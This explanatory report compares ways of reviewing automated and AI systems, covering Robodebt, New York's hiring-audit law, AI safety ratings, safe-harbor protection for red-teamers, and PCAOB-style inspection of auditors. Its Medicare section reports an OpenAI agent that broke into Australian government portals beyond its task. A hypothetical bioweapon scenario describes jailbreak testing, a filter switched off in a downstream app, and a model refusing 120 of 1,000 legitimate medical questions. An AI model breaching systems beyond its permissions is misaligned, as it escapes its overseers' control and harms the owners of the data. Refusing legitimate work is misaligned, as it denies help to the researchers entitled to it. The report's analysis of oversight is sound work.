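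A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission could demand internal documents and question ministers and officials under oath. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the planned income averaging didn't comply with the law.

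Other bodies had chances to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but didn't settle whether it was lawful. The Royal Commission found that departments had misled the Ombudsman's office, and that the office had let officials influence the wording of its report. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so others with the same problem couldn't easily learn of the rulings. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a court case that a legal aid organisation had helped bring.

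The Ombudsman's failure shows that even a reviewer with legal powers can go wrong if it trusts an agency's account of its own legal position. The Royal Commission was far more thorough, but it reported more than three years after averaging stopped. It recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions but couldn't order the government to create one. In October 2026, the Ombudsman was still criticising an aged-care algorithm that assessors had no power to override.

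### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bans certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

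impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Auditors don't have to check for age or disability bias, or test whether recruiters notice the tool's mistakes. They also don't have to check whether the tool picks good candidates, and one that chose applicants at random would usually get excellent ratios.

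Human involvement can take a tool outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule people's conclusions. An employer can conclude that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and then publish nothing. As with the credit scores in the SCHUFA case, someone would have to examine real decisions to find out whether the recruiters do treat the score that way.

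Lucas Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance from outside in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents a job applicant should be able to find. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used an automated hiring tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the rules. The researchers had no power to demand the records that would distinguish these employers from ones hiding a tool.

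The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, did have the power to audit the city department that enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025, his auditors reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while they found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). One company could account for more than one potential case, so the findings don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But if even a third of the cases were genuine, the department had missed most of the violations among the companies it reviewed.

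The department also relied heavily on complaints, but it received only two in the law's first two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. The low number isn't reassuring because, as the Comptroller's office explains in a summary republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know when a tool has assessed them. The office adds that the department struggled to spot violations by employers that hadn't disclosed their use of AI. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective".

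The city had required audits and appointed a regulator, but the audits measured only part of the problem, and the regulator overlooked many employers that may not have published an audit. The students found this out by checking hundreds of employers, and the Comptroller by looking at what the regulator had done about them. Neither knew how many employers used a tool without disclosing it.

DiNapoli's office later audited the city government's own use of AI and found that the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

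### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had given it a task that involved researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, largely from government emails and text messages.

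| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after searching past training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notices the email almost 36 hours later |
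| 15 September | Its staff confirm the flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |

A parliamentary committee already studying AI called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). Sam Altman declined. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised at a public hearing on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

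The committee obtained some useful admissions from Kwon. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI had waited to understand the facts first, but should have told the government much sooner. The company has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

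The committee could not check other answers in the room. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unauthorised way. As evidence, he said the company had warned the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is one success, but nobody outside the company knows how many similar incidents the alarm missed. Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government sites. That is reassuring, but an earlier Anthropic review had missed a batch of transcripts.

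On 23 November, after a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of correspondence. The correspondence revealed delays by the government as well as OpenAI, and showed that staff worried the company might announce the breach before ministers were ready. A review by OpenAI alone would probably not have revealed this. Parliaments can also find fault with themselves. *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (NL Times, 2024) reports that a Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the pursuit of benefit fraud concluded that parliament had approved bad laws and failed to correct them.

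Even after the hearing and the correspondence, the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of much of what the agent did. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered supporting evidence to the agency's security staff. An independent technical reviewer would need the agent's full transcript and the portal's logs to confirm the company's account, some of which might help other attackers.

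### Ratings of AI companies

The AI Safety Index compares leading AI companies using grades from A to F. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Staff collect company policies, published test results and questionnaire answers. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. In the summer 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+ overall.

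The questionnaire can reveal facts that companies haven't advertised. The Future of Life Institute asked whether they had commissioned independent tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a particular model. xAI said no. OpenAI named several testers and said it has the final say on what its system cards include about their findings. Zhipu AI ticked "yes" but preferred not to name its testers. It wrote that it "intend[s] to share" its model with them, so a grader can't tell from the answer whether any testing took place.

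A good published policy is also weak evidence that a safeguard works, because companies with poor safeguards can publish one too. Suppose half of all companies have effective safeguards, and that 90% of these publish a detailed policy, as do 80% of the rest. The chance that a company with a policy has effective safeguards is:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

This is barely more than the 50% chance estimated before checking for a policy. For a company without a policy, the chance falls to about 33%. With these figures, finding no policy changes the estimate more than finding one.

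The Index includes some results from safety benchmarks, which are better evidence about refusals. But its overall grades combine these results with judgements about company governance and openness, so a company could improve its grade without making its chatbot harder to misuse. The Index is most useful for comparing what companies disclose and for finding claims that somebody should test.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

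Testing refusals properly requires trying to defeat them, which AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid. A company could then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Social media companies have done similar things. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, and AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram after what it described as a threat from Facebook.

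In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers who test their systems in good faith and report flaws responsibly. The first is not to take legal action against them. The second is not to suspend their accounts, with an independent body to decide who qualifies or to hear appeals. Without such a body, a company could protect friendly researchers and exclude critics.

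American law only partly protects independent researchers. A federal court in Washington ruled in 2020 that breaking a website's terms of service isn't in itself a crime under the main federal hacking law. In 2024 the government declined to exempt AI safety research from a copyright rule against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought companies' control of their platforms was the real obstacle. That reasoning is a good argument for protecting researchers' accounts too, since a researcher who is safe from prosecution still can't test a product without access to it.

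In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but gives them no similar right to study a bank's credit tool or a welfare office.

Protection for researchers should come with conditions, because a criminal could claim to be doing research and a published jailbreak is easy to reuse. The conditions could reasonably require researchers to avoid harming other users, tell the company before publishing, and withhold working attack instructions. But the company shouldn't be able to delay publication indefinitely by never fixing the fault.

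### When public review is worth its costs

Public review is most valuable when the government runs a system, or when the bodies that normally check it may have failed. It is also useful when people can't complain because they don't know a system has judged them, as with many job applicants in New York.

A reviewer who publishes everything may expose personal data or help attackers, and witnesses may say less in public than in private. One solution is for technical staff to examine sensitive evidence privately, then publish their conclusions and a list of what they couldn't disclose.

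Public reviewers find it harder to supply expertise. According to *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), Dutch local councillors doubt that they know enough about AI, and only a few local audit offices examine it, and only sporadically. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) describes a similar problem in American government, where generalist overseers who can't judge a technical decision tend to check the procedure instead. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during a case about emissions, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

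Caputo hopes AI could help overseers query large technical records themselves. This might save a small audit office a lot of time, but the agents METR used to search OpenAI's transcripts made serious mistakes, so the office would still need someone who could check the results.

Most public reviewers can't order anyone to act, but their recommendations have more force if the organisation must reply by a fixed date and the reviewer later repeats the test. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, New York's enforcement department has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The Comptroller's auditors could check whether the department has improved by taking another sample of companies and again comparing the violations they find with those the department finds.

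## Which reviewer suits which question?

New York's Comptroller could show that a city department was missing violations of the hiring law, but he couldn't fine an employer or rule on what the law means. Every reviewer has limits like these, so the choice depends on what someone needs to find out and what should happen afterwards.

| | Auditor | Regulator | Incident reviewer | Legal review body | Independent public reviewer |
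|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Does the safeguard meet stated criteria? | Is the operator meeting its duties, and what must it change? | Why did this failure happen? | Is the system or decision lawful? | Are the operator and its usual checkers serving the public? |
| Timing | Before use or at intervals | Any stage | After a failure | Usually after a dispute; before use for weapons | Often after complaints |
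| Access | What the contract allows | What the law lets it demand | Legal powers if official, otherwise the operator's consent | Courts can order evidence; other reviewers may rely on their employer | From sworn testimony to public documents only |
| Independence | Weak if the operator chooses and pays | Usually good, but open to capture and political pressure | Depends on who ordered the inquiry | Strong for courts, weak for in-house lawyers | Usually strong |
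| Technical skill | Often high in a narrow field | Uneven | Often high | Low without expert witnesses | Uneven |
| Power to compel change | None | Orders and penalties | None | Binding orders from courts | Rarely any |
| Publicity | Often only the client sees the report | Partial | Full for most official inquiries, otherwise negotiated | Full for most judgments, very little for weapons | Full, except for sensitive evidence |

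An embedded evaluator belongs in the auditor's column, with better access.

The question matters most when choosing a reviewer, because a reviewer with strong powers can still answer the wrong question. A court, for example, can make a company hand over every email about a filter and then rule that the company broke no law, even if the filter works poorly.

If the operator may be hiding something, access and the power to compel change matter more than technical skill, because skill is easier to bring in from outside. A regulator can hire a biologist for a month and a judge can appoint an expert, but an auditor shut out by the company can't give itself the power to demand records.

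A reviewer's independence depends less on what type of reviewer it is than on who can hire, fire or fund it. A military lawyer reviewing his own ministry's weapon is probably less independent than an auditor paid by a central fund.

Checkers with the most access to secret evidence are usually the most restricted in what they can publish about it. A checker can also be unsuitable because it acts too late. A court judgment three years after the harm may compensate someone who lost a loan, but it can't undo an attack with a biological weapon.

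### When should a public body do the work?

Governments can run tests themselves or leave them to private firms. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at how nine auditing systems divide this work, in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and company accounts. They then proposed three steps for deciding who should audit advanced AI:

1. Decide how critical the check is. A check is more critical when failure could seriously harm outsiders, when experts don't understand the risk well, when testing the developer's claims is expensive, or when the evidence is sensitive. Critical checks need a public body or experts whom it appoints. A company should choose its own auditor only if the risk is well understood and the test is standard.
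2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. If there are many checks to do and none involves sensitive information, private firms may cope better.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence and resources fit the answers to the first two steps.

In aviation, public authorities help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. Radio devices are less dangerous and far more numerous, so private bodies test and judge them, and the public authority checks those bodies.

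Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in testing AI for critical risks, especially where testers need to see a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private firms could review companies' management and security and run standard benchmarks. The two can also share a job. For example, a public body might design a test, have a private laboratory run it, and then judge the results.

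The study describes who does the checking in each industry but doesn't measure whether it works. Aviation authorities may do so much of the checking themselves partly for historical reasons. So the three steps are a sensible way to organise the choice, but they don't prove that public auditors catch more faults.

Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* gives a reason to distrust the private option. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade packages of loans. If one agency wouldn't award the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant one. The government had certified the agencies, but this didn't remove their incentive to please the banks. This example supports the first step's warning about auditors the company selects, but it doesn't show that a government department would have graded the loans better.

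#### Do governments have the skill?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States might need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI, with up to a dozen testing for a single threat. They call these figures rough and base them on the industry's size in 2024. At the FDA, more than 70% of audit team members are technical specialists.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, doubts that the Trump administration has such people. It says senior officials fired a new head of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, within days of hiring him, and that the remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of a security crisis over new models. The author also complains that nobody knew what standard a model had to meet before release, and that the government might keep any new standard secret. A note on the post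 says it isn't OpenAI's official or unofficial view.

Britain's AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, which is good evidence that a government can recruit skilled testers. The complaint about CAISI is more about political control than whether governments can be competent. Publicly appointed outside experts could fill a shortage of skills, but a minister who dislikes their findings might still dismiss them. For this sort of reason, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator under White House control (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

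#### What if the government is the user?

The three steps work less well when the government uses the system itself. Stein and colleagues considered civilian audits of models that private companies develop. A defence ministry is also a public body, but it is hardly independent when it reviews its own targeting software.

Before using the three steps, one should therefore ask whether the government is the user. If it is, the department being checked shouldn't be able to dismiss the checker or cut its funding. A national audit office that reports to parliament is one example of such a checker. Caputo suggests several layers for American agencies. Each agency would have its own audit unit, and inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would add outside checks. A central office would focus on the systems with the greatest effects. He warns that an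 agency's own auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review.

### A benefits agency's fraud flags

Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI system that flags 2,000 claims a month as possible fraud. A caseworker reviews each flag, and the agency stops the payment only if the caseworker agrees. The agency tells parliament that nobody will lose money through a computer error.

Before the agency uses the system, a government lawyer from outside the agency should check what evidence the law requires to stop a payment. Otherwise an auditor might certify that caseworkers apply a rule accurately when the rule itself is unlawful. The lawyer explains the legal test in writing to the auditor, who uses it to decide which flags are wrong.

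The national audit office chooses and pays the auditor, so the agency can't pick a lenient one. Parliament sets the pass mark, which is that caseworkers must reject at least 80% of wrong flags and no more than 10% of correct ones.

The auditor gives the caseworkers several hundred closed cases, including 100 wrong flags. The caseworkers reject 66 of the wrong flags, so their true hit rate is probably between about 56% and 75%, and they fail the test. The agency finds that caseworkers have only ten minutes for each case and raises the limit to 25. When the auditor repeats the test with new cases, the caseworkers reject 88 of the 100 wrong flags, which suggests a hit rate of about 80% to 93%, and they reject few correct flags.

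They have passed, but the agency's promise to parliament is still false. If 600 of the 2,000 monthly flags are wrong and caseworkers miss 12% of those errors, 72 people will wrongly lose their payments every month. Elected politicians, rather than the auditor, should decide whether the system is worth that harm and how quickly people must be able to appeal.

The auditor sends its full report to the agency, the regulator and the audit office. The report gives the software version, the 25 minutes per case and a list of what the auditor didn't test. For example, the auditor didn't test how much fraud the system misses, because caseworkers see only the claims the system flags.

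While the system is in use, the agency's own audit unit plants a few wrong flags every week and withdraws any that a caseworker accepts. It sends the regulator monthly figures for flags, review times and successful appeals. An inspector general occasionally repeats some of the unit's work.

In the seventh month, the supplier updates the software and the number of flags rises to 5,000, so the same staff again have ten minutes for each one. The regulator should treat the audit as out of date and make the agency limit the number of flags until the auditor repeats the test.

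Suppose instead that the regulator overlooks the figures, and a woman loses her payments for three months because the new software confused her with somebody else. An incident reviewer then needs the power to demand records from both the agency and the supplier. The regulator shouldn't lead this inquiry, because its own failure to act is one of the things to investigate.

The reviewer traces the mistake to the update and the shorter reviews, then recommends what the agency, the supplier and the regulator should change. The reviewer also tells the agency how to search for other people the software has confused, so that it can repay them without waiting for complaints. The ombudsman later checks a sample of these cases to confirm that the agency has paid.

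If the agency disputes the woman's claim, a tribunal decides whether it had enough evidence to stop her payments. The agency should produce the record of what the caseworker saw, the software version and both reports, since the woman can't get them herself. The tribunal shouldn't accept the 88% result as proof that her caseworker was careful. That result describes a group of caseworkers who had 25 minutes for each case, so it doesn't establish what one caseworker did in ten minutes.

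The tribunal then sends its ruling to the regulator and, unlike the tribunal in the early Robodebt cases, publishes it.

### A model that must refuse help with biological weapons

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model and claims that the model won't give an untrained person useful help with making a biological weapon. Testing that claim is a critical check under Stein and colleagues' first step. People outside the company would suffer the harm, testing takes rare skills, and a successful jailbreak is itself dangerous information. Only a few models are capable enough to need the test, so a public body could do much of the testing.

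| Stage | Who checks | What they check | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | A government institute with security-cleared biologists | Whether experts can get dangerous help from the model and from each product built on it | A full report to the regulator and a summary to the public |
| Before release | A private auditor whom the regulator appoints | Whether filters run on every route, and how well the company protects the model's weights | A list of routes and weaknesses to the institute and the regulator |
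| During use | The company, with an outside evaluator who can read its logs | Whether monitors catch planted attempts, and what users have found | New jailbreaks and notice of every important change to the institute |
| After a failure | An incident reviewer with legal powers and security clearance | How the request got past each safeguard, and whether anyone else used the same method | Causes to the regulator, and a warning without working instructions to other companies |
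| Legal dispute | A court, with a neutral, security-cleared expert | Whether the company broke a duty or misled anyone | A public judgment, with dangerous details in a sealed part |

The institute gives 12 testers 20 working days. On the ninth day they find a universal jailbreak. The company changes its filter, and the institute tests the new version before release. The testers send it 3,000 varied harmful requests, and it refuses them all. Its failure rate on similar requests is probably below 0.1%, but someone may still find a new jailbreak.

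The testers also send 1,000 legitimate questions from hospitals and vaccine researchers, and the system refuses 120 of them. The institute can report this figure, but the regulator should decide whether the protection justifies that many refusals, because testers who spend their days looking for dangerous answers may care too little about useful ones.

Six weeks after release, a user gets usable instructions through a tutoring app that another firm built on the model. That firm had switched off a filter, and the auditor had listed the possible routes before the app existed. The regulator orders the company to close that route within hours, before anyone knows the full cause. The company preserves the logs and the exact version of the model. Police look for the user, while the incident reviewer finds out why the company let the other firm switch off the filter.

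The regulator later sues because the company advertised that "every product" contained the filter. The court needs to know what the company knew when it made that claim, and the auditor's list is useful evidence. But reading the jailbreak aloud in open court would help future attackers, so a neutral expert can test it privately and tell the judge whether it works.

Much of this arrangement doesn't exist in the United States. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to monitor their models for risks that include biological threats, to have an internal team check the monitoring, and to bring in an outside auditor and a board committee. The Accord doesn't name the auditors or specify exactly what they must test, and no federal agency supervises it. A company could comply with a much easier test than the one above.

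### Where responsibility falls between bodies

Several bodies can report the same finding when only one has tested it, which makes the evidence seem stronger than it is. For example, a supplier tests its own filter, an auditor accepts the result, and a regulator cites the auditor. The public sees three documents based on one measurement. If the supplier's test had a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 10% chance that all three documents are wrong. Three independent tests with the same error rate would all be wrong only 0.1% of the time.

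Each report should state which facts its author measured and which came from someone else. A regulator doesn't have to repeat every measurement, but it should repeat any that would change its decision if wrong.

A related problem arises when different people check different parts of a system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on auditing AI systems with several connected parts. Over 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals, and most lacked an external, independent auditor. Many reused tools for evaluating individual components. In the tutoring app, the model and the filter might each have passed its own test, but nobody had tested the app as a whole.

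Secrecy can leave a question that no outsider can answer. A fraud-detection company may refuse to show an auditor its code, so the auditor can't tell why the system makes mistakes. If the benefits agency also refuses to show the company its claimants' files, the company can't see that the system is making them. The problem is worse for military systems, because a supplier may lack access to classified records of use, and an outside auditor may lack access to both those records and the model. Before anyone buys such a system, the contract or the law should name one checker who can see all the evidence. Stein and colleagues suggest security clearances for those who test the inner workings of the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues would give boards, and sometimes regulators, the full audit report even if the public sees a redacted one.

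Systems can also change after a review. The operator usually knows first, but it has a reason to call the change minor if a new review would be expensive. The checker and the operator can avoid a dispute by agreeing in advance which changes would invalidate the finding. For the benefits agency, these could be any retraining of the model or a 20% cut in review time. For the chatbot, they could include any new way for users to switch off a filter. If such a change occurs, the operator should have to tell everybody who relied on the finding, including customers and insurers.

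### Who checks the checkers?

Desai (2026), an article on the Accord in *Schellman CEO*, has the subtitle "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is a good one, although Desai has an interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits. There are four main ways to check a checker.

Accreditation means that a recognised body examines a checker's staff and procedures and confirms that the checker is competent to do a certain kind of work. In American aviation, for example, outside auditors must complete training in the industry's quality standard, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. Accreditation can keep out people who lack basic skills, but it doesn't establish that an accredited auditor did a particular job honestly. In Gujarat, certified auditors filed many false reports.

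Repeat testing, which the Gujarat experiment used, is better at catching dishonest or careless work.

Published methods let outsiders look for mistakes in how a checker works, even if they can't see the evidence. A checker can describe how it chose its cases and graded the answers while keeping the cases private. Methods also need regular revision. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

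Inspectors can also visit audit firms and examine a sample of their work. The best-known example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The act followed the collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had hidden its financial problems while its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, oversees the PCAOB and approves its budget.

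According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), the PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its staff choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report, and then the PCAOB must publish the final version.

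The PCAOB publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm doesn't fix the problems within 12 months. PCAOB (2026) announced on 1 September that it had published such criticisms from two earlier reports. This gives firms a reason to improve without punishing those that do so quickly.

### The inspectorate's record

In 2025, inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms and found that the auditor lacked enough evidence in 23% of them, down from 38% in 2024 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The figure was 46% in 2023. Among the four largest firms, it rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

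Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so these percentages don't describe the average audit. Weak evidence also doesn't mean that a company's accounts are wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the audit industry, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. Still, the inspectors found that many auditors had given an opinion without enough evidence, which investors couldn't have discovered themselves.

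It is harder to tell whether the inspections have improved audits. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explains the big firms' improvement from 2024 to 2025. Its author suspects that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, and it approved a 9.4% cut in the PCAOB's 2026 budget (SEC, 2026). Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* also records a drop in enforcement actions, from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025.

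The author admits that this explanation is speculative, and some evidence counts against it. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* reports that the board's acting chair announced improving results in 2025, before the present chair took office. Results also improved at many smaller American firms. But Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that inspectors worldwide found slightly more faulty audits in 2025 than in 2024, so the American firms weren't simply following a global trend.

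American law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections confidential, so outsiders can't settle the matter. If the PCAOB published how many findings it dropped after each firm objected, without naming the firm's clients, its figures would be easier to trust.

An inspectorate for AI auditors could publish such figures from the start. It should also do more than read the auditor's files, since a complete file can describe a bad test. Its inspectors could attack the same saved version of a chatbot, or give some of the same caseworkers new cases, then compare their results with the auditor's.
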